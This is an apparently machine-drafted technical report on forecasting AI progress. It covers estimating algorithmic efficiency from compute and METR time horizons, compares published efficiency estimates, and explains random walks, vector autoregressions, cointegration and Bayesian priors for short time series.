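Estimating γ requires models that differ in compute but not in methods. Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each include several sizes trained with nearly the same recipe. They inferred Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. After adjusting for the balance between model size and training data, they estimated γ at about 0.454, so ten times as much compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

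The two growth rates come from the non-Chinese models in METR's data that have compute estimates. They imply that efficiency grows by 1.265 a year in natural logarithms (95% confidence interval 0.667 to 3.614), which is about 3.5× a year (1.9× to 37×), or 0.55 OOM. As a rough check, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year in natural logarithms. Dividing that by 0.454 gives 2.62, and subtracting compute growth of 1.35 (3.9× a year) leaves 1.27, close to the published 1.265.

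The interval comes from 10,000 paired resamples of the METR data, which keep each model's horizon together with its compute figure. Each resample gives new growth rates, which Whitfill and colleagues combined with a value of γ drawn from a normal distribution around their estimate. The interval extends much further upwards than downwards partly because γ is in the denominator. In the rough check, lowering γ by 0.1 raises efficiency growth by 0.74, while raising it by 0.1 lowers growth by only 0.47.

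This procedure can't detect an error that affects all the compute figures, or a difference in elasticity between frontier models and the two open-weight families. A curve in which elasticity falls as compute grows fits the data slightly better than a constant one, which is some evidence of such a difference. If elasticity is lower at the frontier, efficiency has grown faster than 3.5× a year.

The estimate depends even more on the choice of period. With γ at 0.454 and compute growing 5× a year, METR's doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 implies efficiency growth of 3.4× a year, while its doubling time of 131 days since 2023 implies 14×. The whole acceleration is counted as efficiency growth, including any part that comes from a measurement artefact.

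### Why errors in compute and efficiency offset each other

Because the equation subtracts compute growth, an error in the compute estimate produces an equal and opposite error in the efficiency estimate. Suppose capability growth implies effective compute growth of 1.2 OOM a year. If compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, efficiency grows by 0.5. An analyst who overestimates compute growth at 0.8 will underestimate efficiency growth at 0.4, and the total will still be 1.2.

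The estimation errors are therefore negatively correlated. If the error in compute growth has standard deviation s_C, and the error in g_Y / γ is independent of it with standard deviation s_S, then the correlation between the errors in compute and efficiency growth is

−s_C / √(s_C² + s_S²).

The error in effective compute growth, the sum of the two rates, has standard deviation s_S alone. With invented values of 0.15 for s_C and 0.10 for s_S, the correlation between the errors in the two rates is −0.83. A forecaster who draws the rates independently would get a standard deviation of 0.23 for effective compute growth instead of 0.10, making the interval more than twice as wide as it should be.

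With published figures, the correction is much smaller. Epoch AI's interval for compute growth implies an s_C of about 0.05 OOM. The interval from Whitfill and colleagues, if treated as normal, implies a standard deviation of about 0.33 for efficiency growth. The correlation is then only −0.16, and drawing compute and efficiency independently widens the interval for effective compute by about 3%. Uncertainty about the elasticity and the growth of the horizon is much larger than uncertainty about compute. The offset becomes important when compute is poorly known, as it is for the closed models of 2026. A forecaster who widens the compute range for these models has to make efficiency lower where compute is higher, and higher where compute is lower.

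Combining an efficiency estimate with a different elasticity from the one used to infer it causes a larger error. A lower γ implies higher efficiency growth, and each matched pair reproduces the same past growth in the horizon, 3.3× a year in the rough check. If a forecaster combines the efficiency growth implied by a γ of 0.354 with a γ of 0.554, the projected growth becomes 6.4× a year. The opposite mismatch gives 2.1×. Forecasters can avoid this error by keeping compute growth, efficiency growth and γ together from each resample, because the published interval for efficiency doesn't show which γ produced which rate.

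The negative correlation also depends on estimating γ from separate data. If an analyst instead estimates γ from the same compute figures, and the differences in log compute are all 10% too large, the estimated γ falls by a factor of 1.1 and the estimated growth rates of compute and efficiency are both 10% too high. The error affects both rates equally because efficiency is measured in units of compute.

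Future shocks can also move compute and algorithmic efficiency in the same direction, because more compute allows more experiments. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, efficiency growth settles at a fixed multiple of experimental compute growth, and they cite an estimate of about 0.95 for that multiple at OpenAI. A real increase of 0.1 OOM a year in experimental compute growth would therefore eventually raise efficiency growth by almost 0.1. By contrast, overstating past training compute growth by 0.1 lowers the estimate of efficiency growth by 0.1.

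Some historical evidence supports the positive link. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

### What the training-efficiency estimates measure

The usual historical reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the study covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed for fixed performance in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×.

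The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of 2× to 6× a year, which matches this interval. However, Epoch AI reports that a recalculation with updated data gives 1.5× to 64×. The original statistical model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. The 3× estimate is therefore reasonable for past growth, but the range of 2× to 6× is too narrow for a forecast. That range also leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

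*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the same subtraction to its own capability scale. It models capability as k × log(compute) + b, where k is how strongly capability responds to compute and b represents the quality of the methods. Among frontier models, b rises by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by the average k, 0.168, gives 1.77 in natural logarithms, or about a 6× gain in algorithmic efficiency a year.

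The average k comes from only three model families. Llama gives a k of 0.18 and efficiency growth of 5× a year, Llama 2 gives 0.20 and 4×, and Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. The full range for efficiency growth is 1× to 50× a year. The paper questions the Llama 3.1 result but gives no strong reason to exclude it.

The gap between the central estimates of 3.5× and 6× understates how much their inputs differ, because the differences partly cancel. The *Rosetta Stone* paper includes a conversion from its capability scale to the time horizon. Under that conversion, its average k corresponds to an elasticity of 0.62, higher than the 0.454 of Whitfill and colleagues, which would lower the efficiency estimate. But its capability trend corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months instead of seven, which would raise the estimate. The following table combines each trend with each elasticity,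 holding compute growth at 4.5× a year.

| Illustrative efficiency growth | Elasticity 0.454 | Elasticity 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 7 months | 3.0× | 1.5× |
| Horizon doubles every 4 months | 19× | 5.9× |

The two published combinations are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the differences partly cancel. The other two are equally defensible and differ by a factor of about 13.

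The paper also estimates k from all models with compute figures, which gives 0.22 and efficiency growth of 2.7× a year (95% interval 1.1× to 6.5×). This interval is narrower because there are more data, but the growth estimate is biased downwards. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope across all models attributes some of the gain from methods to compute. The wider interval from the model families is preferable for a forecast.

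The dependence on scale described earlier is another difficulty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023 at frontier levels of compute, or 2.2× a year. The shift from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 72% of the logarithmic gain at 2023 levels of compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress over a decade could be as low as 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give for hardware. A single growth rate for efficiency therefore applies only near the scale at which it was estimated. The frontier figure is an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP.

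### Catch-up progress and the efficiency of the frontier

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, gives much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat a capability after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress, by contrast, is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, for a given path of compute.

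Catch-up is easier to observe than frontier progress because the models that use less compute exist. Measuring frontier progress requires an estimate of what old methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone used on them at the time. Catch-up may also be faster, since followers know that the result is possible and can train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation). In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it copied with 3% of the training compute. But distillation doesn't let a leading developer reach new capabilities with the same compute, so catch-up rates don't belong in a forecast of effective compute at the frontier. They are useful for a legislator who wants to know how soon models below a compute threshold will match today's best models.

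For each capability level, Scher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or 16×. The mean, using subjective weights, is 1.76 OOM a year, or 57×, which Scher rounds to 60× in the title.

The slopes range from 2× to 30,000× a year. The highest is for a capability level with six models released within seven months. Without that level, the weighted mean falls to 1.39 OOM, or 25×, so the median is a safer summary. Scher's own forecast for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

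Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. He argued that their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. When Scher reran the analysis without both models, the weighted mean fell to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, though he still thought the drop in the mean was large for so few data points.

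His other objections are stronger. Developers may tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to use, which measures of training compute leave out. Both would make catch-up look faster than it is. Even so, Shah agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up, and he predicted that the training compute needed to reach one capability level would fall by a factor of about 13 in the year to September 2026.

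### Inference prices

Inference prices, the prices of running finished models, also provide evidence about algorithmic efficiency. Tadepalli reports that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. These figures include the effects of cheaper hardware and changes in what developers charge. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used open-weight models and removed the gains from hardware, which left a fall of 3.22× a year (90% interval 1.54× to 6.75×) on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

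Inference can become more efficient without training becoming more efficient. For example, a developer who trains a small model for longer than usual uses more training compute but gets a model that needs less compute to run. Tadepalli cites a tradeoff of roughly one order of magnitude of inference compute for one to two orders of magnitude of training compute.

Similar estimates of algorithmic progress can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of 8 months from Epoch AI, 6 months from a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 7½ months from *The Price of Progress*. Epoch AI's figure measures the compute needed to train models, while the figure from *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running them, so their closeness is only weak evidence for either.

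| Estimate | Growth a year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | Pretraining compute for fixed performance, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× (1.9× to 37×) | Growth in the time horizon not explained by training compute |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (1× to 50×) | Growth in a benchmark-based score not explained by training compute |
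| Scher | 16× to 60× | Training compute needed to match an earlier model, 2023–2025 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) | Cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score, net of hardware |

### Pooling estimates of different quantities

Tadepalli, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, needs a single rate of efficiency growth to calculate whether AI research could become self-accelerating. He combines four estimates to get the rate for efficiency in use, expressing rates in natural logarithms.

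| Estimate | Rate a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inference prices on GPQA Diamond | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Pretraining compute for language models | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image classification | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92, or 2.5× a year. Tadepalli averages the spreads of the four sources to get a 95% range around it of 0.42 to 2.02, or 1.5× to 7.5× a year. This range does not account for disagreement between the sources, so it would be the same if all four central estimates were 0.92.

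Tadepalli averages the centres and spreads of the probability distributions and calls this a linear pool, but that term usually means averaging the distributions themselves. Doing that with his inputs gives a 95% range of about 0.07 to 2.5. It also gives a probability of about one in six that efficiency grows by less than 0.2 a year (1.2×), because one source with a weight of one sixth implies growth that slow. In his version, that probability is below one in 10,000. The choice of pooling method matters because efficiency growth is the largest source of uncertainty in his simulations.

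However, averaging the distributions makes sense only if the sources estimate the same quantity, or if the forecaster is unsure which source measures the right quantity. Tadepalli acknowledges that none of the four sources exactly measures the quantity he is estimating. The inference data also cover only April 2024 to November 2025, while the other three sources begin around 2012.

The rate of 0.09 from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows the problem most clearly. It leaves out scale-dependent changes, and including them would give about 0.80. A forecaster who holds compute fixed, as Tadepalli does, has a reason to leave them out, but then the pretraining estimate of 0.99 is too high for the same purpose. A forecaster who expects compute to keep growing has to include them. An average that includes both rates mixes two definitions of algorithmic progress, when the forecaster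 needs to choose one.

A joint forecast of compute, efficiency and capability needs the training efficiency of frontier models. The estimates from Whitfill and colleagues and from the *Rosetta Stone* paper come closest to measuring this. A forecaster can still use the other estimates by modeling each one as the target rate plus an uncertain difference, which should be large for catch-up and inference prices. The two closest estimates should not count as independent evidence, because both rely on Epoch AI's compute figures and on the Llama 3.1 models.

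Efficiency remains an inferred quantity however many estimates are available. If γ is fixed, it is calculated by subtraction and is an exact function of compute and capability. Entering all three into a statistical model as separate data counts the same information twice, and standard fitting methods fail because any one series follows exactly from the other two. The model should treat compute and capability as the data, and either calculate efficiency from each draw or estimate it as an unobserved quantity.

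## Forecasting several series together with a vector autoregression

A forecaster with quarterly series for compute and capability still needs a model of how each quarter's changes depend on earlier ones. Economists have used the vector autoregression (VAR) for this since the 1980s, for example to forecast inflation, output and interest rates together. But a VAR has many parameters and the AI series are short, so it is only worth using if it forecasts better than a much simpler model, the random walk with drift.

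### The random walk with drift

In a random walk with drift, a series changes each period by a constant average amount μ, the drift, plus an unpredictable shock n:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t.

Here y is the logarithm of compute or of the time horizon, or the ECI in points. The forecast τ periods ahead is the latest value plus τ times the average past change.

Many AI forecasts fit a straight line to the data and treat deviations from it as independent, as *The Price of Progress* does with the logarithm of inference prices. On that assumption, an unusually good quarter has no effect on later ones, and the series should return to the line. In a random walk, the gain is permanent, so uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

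Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast it grows. The forecast error has two parts:

τ × (μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks.

Suppose the shocks are independent and have variance σ². The average of m past changes then has variance σ²/m, so the error in the drift contributes τ²σ²/m to the variance of the forecast error. The future shocks contribute τσ². The total is

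σ²(τ + τ²/m).

With 12 quarters of past changes and a forecast two years ahead, m is 12 and τ is 8. The variance is σ² × (8 + 64/12) = 13.3σ², and the standard deviation is 3.65σ. Treating the estimated drift as exact would give a standard deviation of 2.83σ. Uncertainty about the drift accounts for 40% of the variance.

The forecaster also has to estimate σ, which makes extreme errors more likely, so Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with Student's t, which has heavier tails. With 12 past changes, the 90% interval extends 1.80 standard deviations either way instead of 1.645. If the ECI gains 14 points a year and its quarterly changes have an illustrative standard deviation of 2 points, the forecast gain over two years is 28 ± 13 points.

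Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. They fitted the model to five yearly changes at a time and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted size.

They attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that above-average changes tend to follow other above-average changes. The model matches the errors if part of each shock carries over into the next period, giving neighbouring changes a correlation of 0.45. In the ECI example, this would widen the interval from ±13 to about ±17 points. But the autocorrelation they measured directly in the 53 series was too weak to explain the errors, so the higher value may also reflect something else, such as drifts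 that change over time.

Their sample also favours steady progress because it excludes 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to exclude.

They also found that technologies that improved faster were more erratic, which suggests caution about AI's fast growth. The standard deviation of yearly changes was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. The fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84 a year. Training compute has grown at 1.61 a year (5×), which would imply a standard deviation of 1.24, or 0.54 OOM. This extrapolates far outside the data, and from falling costs to rising inputs, so it can't replace a direct estimate of compute's volatility.

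The baseline for a joint forecast replaces the single variance σ² with the covariance matrix of the series' shocks. The covariance matrix of the forecast errors is then that matrix multiplied by (τ + τ²/m). Because the whole matrix is multiplied by one number, the correlations between forecast errors are the same at every horizon. For three series, this baseline has three drifts, three variances and three covariances to estimate. Farmer and Lafond did not need the covariances, because they assumed independence when they calculated the chance that solar panels would become cheaper than a competing technology.

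Adding a second series doesn't always improve a forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the random walk with Wright's law, which predicts a technology's cost from its cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size. When production grows at a steady rate, production data add little information beyond the date. Compute could likewise add little to forecasts of capability if it keeps growing steadily.

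### How a VAR works

A VAR predicts each series from recent values of all the series. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, give the general form as

y_t = ν + A₁y_{t−1} + … + A_L y_{t−L} + ε_t.

Here y_t is the list of values in quarter t, and ν is a list of constants. Each A is a table of coefficients, with a row for each series being predicted and a column for each series used as a predictor. The model uses L lags, meaning the previous L quarters. The shocks ε_t are independent from one quarter to the next, but shocks to different series in the same quarter may be correlated. Their covariance matrix, W, describes how large they are and how they vary together.

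If y contains growth rates and every lag coefficient matrix A is zero, the VAR reduces to the baseline random walk with drift ν.

A forecaster can estimate each row by ordinary least squares and calculate W from the residuals. The model is stable if the effect of a shock on growth eventually dies away. With one lag, this requires every eigenvalue of A to be smaller than 1 in absolute value.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which capability is the time horizon and all growth is in OOM a quarter:

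compute growth = constant + 0.5 × last quarter's compute growth + shock,

capability growth = constant + 0.3 × last quarter's compute growth + 0.4 × last quarter's capability growth + shock.

Faster compute growth therefore tends to precede faster capability growth, but capability has no effect on later compute. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.4, so the model is stable. The shocks have variance 0.04 for compute and 0.02 for capability, with covariance 0.01. The calculations below treat all these values as known.

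One quarter ahead, the forecast errors are simply the shocks, and their correlation is 0.01/√(0.04 × 0.02) = 0.35.

In the second quarter, the error in growth combines new shocks with the effects of the old ones. The old compute shock enters the compute error with a weight of 0.5 and the capability error with a weight of 0.3. The old capability shock enters only the capability error, with a weight of 0.4. The variances and covariance are therefore:

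- Compute: 0.04 + 0.5² × 0.04 = 0.05
- Capability: 0.02 + 0.3² × 0.04 + 0.4² × 0.02 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0292
- Covariance: 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.018

The correlation rises to 0.018/√(0.05 × 0.0292) = 0.47. In matrix form, the calculation is W + AWAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped.

Most users want to know what level compute or capability will reach, which depends on cumulative growth. Over two quarters, the first compute shock adds 1.5 times its size to total compute growth, with its full size in the quarter it occurs and half in the next. The covariance matrix of two-quarter growth is W + (I + A)W(I + A)ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. The variances are 0.13 and 0.0712 and the covariance is 0.049, so the correlation is 0.51. The same method extends to longer horizons.

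| Quarters ahead (illustrative) | Standard deviation, compute | Standard deviation, capability | Correlation of cumulative errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 OOM | 0.14 OOM | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.36 OOM | 0.27 OOM | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.63 OOM | 0.50 OOM | 0.65 |
| 8 | 1.01 OOM | 0.86 OOM | 0.73 |

The correlation rises because compute shocks keep affecting capability in later quarters. The chance that both quantities exceed their median forecasts goes from 31% after one quarter to 38% after eight.

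A random walk fitted to a long series from this example would give a correlation of 0.51 at every horizon. It would also put the two-year standard deviations at 0.65 OOM for compute and 0.54 for capability, about a third too low. The VAR can therefore give a wider interval than the baseline even though it uses more information. The same effect made Farmer and Lafond's errors larger than their simple formula predicted.

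### Growth rates, levels and long-run relations

The example uses growth rates because levels can be misleading. Suppose two series each rise by 0.175 OOM a quarter for 15 quarters, with unrelated noise of 0.2 OOM around the trend. Their correlation is about 0.93, only because both rise. Subtracting a straight-line trend from each would remove this correlation, but the same fix would not work for random walks, which wander away from any line. Two unrelated random walks can therefore appear closely related for years, which statisticians call spurious regression.

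Farmer and Lafond found that most of their series, often only 15 or 20 points long, were much too short for tests that distinguish a random walk from a series that returns to its trend. The quarterly AI record since 2023 has no more points than that.

Using growth rates instead of levels reduces the risk of spurious regression but amplifies measurement error. If one quarter's capability score is too high, growth looks too fast in that quarter and too slow in the next. Independent errors in the scores therefore create growth errors with a correlation of −0.5 between neighbouring quarters. A VAR fitted to such data would predict reversals that never happen in the underlying technology.

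Modelling only growth rates also discards information if the levels have a stable long-run relation. Two series are cointegrated if each behaves like a random walk but some weighted combination of them keeps returning to a constant average. The combination's distance from that average helps predict growth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that capability is 0.5 OOM above its long-run relation with compute and that a tenth of the gap closes each quarter. Capability will grow 0.05 OOM less than usual in the next quarter and 0.28 OOM less over two years. A model that uses only growth rates would forecast that the gap persists.

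Economists add the missing term with an error-correction model, which is a VAR in growth rates plus the latest gap between the levels. A precedent in innovation research is a 2006 study by Abdih and Joutz, listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), that used a cointegration model to estimate how research produces new ideas.

Whether compute and capability are cointegrated depends on algorithmic efficiency. In the accounting equation from the previous section, log time horizon minus γ times log compute equals γ times log efficiency, plus a constant. If breakthroughs permanently raise efficiency and occur independently of compute, this difference behaves like a random walk, so compute and capability have no stable relation.

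A stable relation is more plausible if efficiency growth comes from experiments that use compute. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, efficiency cannot far outgrow experimental compute, because further improvements become harder to find. With their elasticity of 0.454 and efficiency growing 0.95 times as fast as compute, a tenfold increase in compute would eventually raise the horizon by 0.454 × 1.95 = 0.89 OOM, assuming that experimental and training compute grow at the same rate.

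Whether to include a long-run relation matters a great deal for a forecast of a compute slowdown, but 15 quarters of data are too few to settle it, especially if departures from that relation take years to close. A forecaster should therefore run the model with and without the relation and report both results.

### Prediction and causation

Economists say that compute Granger-causes capability if past compute growth improves forecasts of capability growth beyond what past capability growth can do alone. The test checks whether the coefficients on past compute are zero. In the worked example the coefficient is 0.3, so compute Granger-causes capability. But as Chen and Wang stress, Granger causality doesn't show what would happen if someone intervened to change compute.

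Investors who expect a breakthrough may pay for more chips before it arrives. Compute would then predict capability even if the extra chips contributed nothing to it. Capability can also drive compute, because impressive models attract money for the next round of chips. The dates can also mislead, because developers use the compute for a model months before they release it.

A VAR also can't determine from the data alone what a compute shock does in the quarter it occurs. The shocks in the example have a correlation of 0.35, which could mean that compute affects capability within the quarter, that capability affects compute, or that something else affects both. If the forecaster assumes that compute comes first, an unexpected 1 OOM of compute growth raises capability by 0.25 OOM at once and by another 0.40 OOM in the next quarter. If the forecaster assumes that capability comes first, the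 same shock has no immediate effect and raises capability by 0.30 OOM in the next quarter. The two assumptions give identical forecasts, but the estimated effect of a compute restriction over two quarters is more than twice as large under the first.

Better evidence on causation has to come from outside the time series. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), which studies computing power and performance in several fields, uses causal language only because specialists in those fields had run experiments on the effect of computing power. For language models, comparable evidence comes from training runs in which developers vary compute and keep the method fixed.

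Data on the seven systems with both a compute estimate and a time horizon cannot replace experiments. Costa fitted a line to these data but points out that the smooth relation does not show whether compute, algorithms, data or the evaluation method caused the improvement.

### Calculating efficiency from the forecast

As the previous section explained, efficiency adds no independent information if γ is fixed, because it follows exactly from compute and capability. The forecaster should therefore fit the VAR to those two series, simulate their future paths and calculate efficiency along each path. In the worked example, with an illustrative γ of 0.5, the efficiency error is twice the capability error minus the compute error. One quarter ahead:

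- Covariance with compute: 2 × 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.02
- Variance of efficiency: 4 × 0.02 + 0.04 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.08
- Correlation with compute: −0.02/√(0.04 × 0.08) = −0.35

After eight quarters, the correlation of the cumulative errors is +0.20. The sign changes because compute raises capability with a delay. When compute jumps unexpectedly, calculated efficiency falls at first, then recovers as capability responds. The initial negative correlation doesn't mean that laboratories with more chips neglect research on methods, since the example includes no such behaviour.

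The correlation also depends on γ, and would be +0.08 after one quarter if γ were 0.2. A forecaster who is unsure of γ should use a different plausible value for each simulated path, because a single fixed value would understate the uncertainty about the dependence between compute and efficiency.

A more direct measure of efficiency would only partly solve the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, as Scher does. This avoids the subtraction but still depends on the same compute figures and capability scores. Experiments that train models with old and new methods, using equal compute, come closer to providing independent evidence.

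The subtraction may also be wrong in principle, because efficiency gains depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. A forecaster then can't treat efficiency and compute as separate contributions that add on a logarithmic scale. A VAR with constant coefficients can't represent this, since the effect of a better algorithm would depend on the current level of compute. The VAR might still work for a year or two of similar growth, but not for a forecast in which compute stops growing and algorithms keep improving.

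### Too many parameters for the data

An unrestricted VAR needs far more data than the AI record provides. With three series and two lags, each of the three equations has a constant and six lag coefficients, which makes 21 coefficients. The covariance matrix adds three variances and three covariances, for a total of 27 parameters.

The roughly 15 quarters since the start of 2023 give 14 quarterly growth rates. The first two serve only as lags, so 12 quarters remain for estimating the seven coefficients in each equation. The evidence is even weaker than that, because the recent compute values for closed models are mostly guesses.

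| Model | Coefficients | Variances and covariances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, two series | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| VAR, two series, one lag | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Random walk, three series | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| VAR, three series, two lags | 21 | 6 | 27 |

Estimating so many coefficients can make the forecasts worse than the baseline's. Estimating six lag coefficients from 12 observations multiplies the expected squared error one quarter ahead by 2.5, so the lags would have to explain at least 60% of the variance in growth to match the random walk. These figures come from a standard formula that assumes independent normal predictors, and are therefore only approximate for a VAR.

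In the worked example, they explain 25% of the variance for compute and 44% for capability. If real AI data were like the example, the larger VAR would probably do worse than the baseline. A VAR with two series and one lag would have a reasonable chance of doing better than the baseline, because it only has to explain about 18% of the variance to do so.

Even the small VAR's coefficients would be very uncertain. Suppose the true effect of last quarter's compute growth on this quarter's, *a*, is 0.5. With 13 usable quarters, the standard error is about 0.24, so a 95% interval covers nearly everything from 0 to 1. This matters most at long horizons, because a shock's effect on the level eventually grows to 1/(1 − *a*) times its initial size. That multiplier is 2 if *a* is 0.5, but 1.1 if *a* is 0.1 and 10 if *a* is 0.9. Short samples also tend to give estimates that are too low, which makes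 forecasts too narrow.

Monthly data would not help much, because the number of model releases would stay the same. The practical options are to use fewer series and lags or to add outside information, usually through Bayesian priors that pull uncertain coefficients towards plausible values.

### Published time-series models of AI progress

Literature searches found no published VAR that covers compute, algorithmic efficiency and capability together, or even two of the three. Unpublished ones may exist, but forecasters can't currently rely on a tested model of this kind.

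Most published work relates AI performance to its inputs without modelling how both develop over time. METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), describes earlier studies that relate benchmark scores to release dates, compute and other inputs. Other studies treat measures separately. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits trends to four capability metrics one at a time.

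Large forecasting models pretrained on many unrelated time series are another option because they need little or no data from the series they forecast. But Chen and Wang note that standard transformer forecasters usually produce single values or separate ranges for each series, which leaves out the dependence between series that a joint forecast needs. Diffusion models can sample whole future paths for several series together, but unlike a VAR, they don't provide tests for long-run relations.

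The closest published work is by Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, who relate the inputs of AI research to its output over five decades. Their compute input K is the total stock of computing hardware in the United States, and their labour input L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts. Output is

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8,

where A is productivity. They measure output in several ways, including research papers, patents, chess ratings and an index of their own that combines results on 8,858 pairs of AI tasks and datasets.

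Douglas and Verstyuk take the exponents from spending data rather than from the AI data. Research organisations in the United States spend about 80% of the value they add on employees, and under standard economic assumptions this share equals the exponent on labour. Estimating the exponents by regression would be unreliable, they explain, because managers adjust compute and staff when they learn that research has become more productive. Douglas and Verstyuk also consider several decades of autocorrelated yearly data a small sample, so they fit only one parameter for each measure of output, the average of log A.

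The model explains why computing resources doubled about every two years but papers and patents only about every ten. With an exponent of 0.2 on compute, papers and patents grow at one-fifth the rate of compute if labour stays constant.

The model does less well on AI performance, which matters more for a capability forecast. The benchmark index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, faster than the model predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing, which their model holds constant, has risen. As evidence, they note that Nvidia's revenue was equivalent to 3% of total US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

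For the benchmark index, the model has an R² of 0.73 with 14 yearly observations. That is weak support, because almost any two rising series would fit fairly well. The fixed exponents rule out the usual form of spurious regression, in which the analyst picks the slope that fits best. But the model has no equations for how compute and labour develop or how shocks to productivity persist. To forecast with it, a user would have to supply future paths for both inputs and for A, along with the dependence between them.

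## Bayesian estimation when there are few observations

In a VAR fitted to a dozen quarters of data, a Bayesian prior keeps poorly constrained coefficients near plausible values. The prior also determines much of the joint forecast, so it needs as much justification as the data.

Economists turned to priors because they had a similar shortage. Litterman (1986), in *Forecasting With Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, pointed out that economic forecasters had enormous databases but few business cycles to learn from. They usually responded by leaving most variables out. Litterman objected that leaving a variable out implies certainty that its coefficient is zero, while including it without a prior treats the coefficient as completely unknown. A prior can express the more realistic belief that the coefficient is probably small.

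He compared the approaches on 3,000 simulated datasets in which six variables affect an outcome. Their coefficients have mean zero and standard deviations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6. These are the results with 13 observations and variables that explain 27% of the variance.

| Method | Squared error, summed over the six coefficients |
|---|---|
| Least squares, all six variables | 4.23 |
| Least squares, variables selected by a stepwise test | 1.87 |
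| Least squares, most important variable only | 0.90 |
| Prior with a variance four times too large | 0.81 |
| Correct prior | 0.62 |

Ignoring the data and setting all six coefficients to zero would give an error of about 1.49. Least squares with every variable gave an error nearly three times as large.

Litterman admits that the comparison favours the Bayesian method, because he drew the coefficients from the distribution he used as the prior. His "wrong" prior was only too loose, and a prior that is too tight or centred on the wrong value could do much worse. When the variables explained 97% of the variance, least squares did almost as well as the correct prior and slightly better than the loose one.

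Suppose the least-squares estimate of a coefficient is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.4, and the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The posterior mean is an average of the estimate and the prior mean, each weighted by one over its variance. The weights are 6.25 for the estimate and 25 for the prior, so the posterior mean is (6.25 × 0.8 + 25 × 0) / 31.25 = 0.16. The posterior standard deviation is 1/√31.25, or about 0.18.

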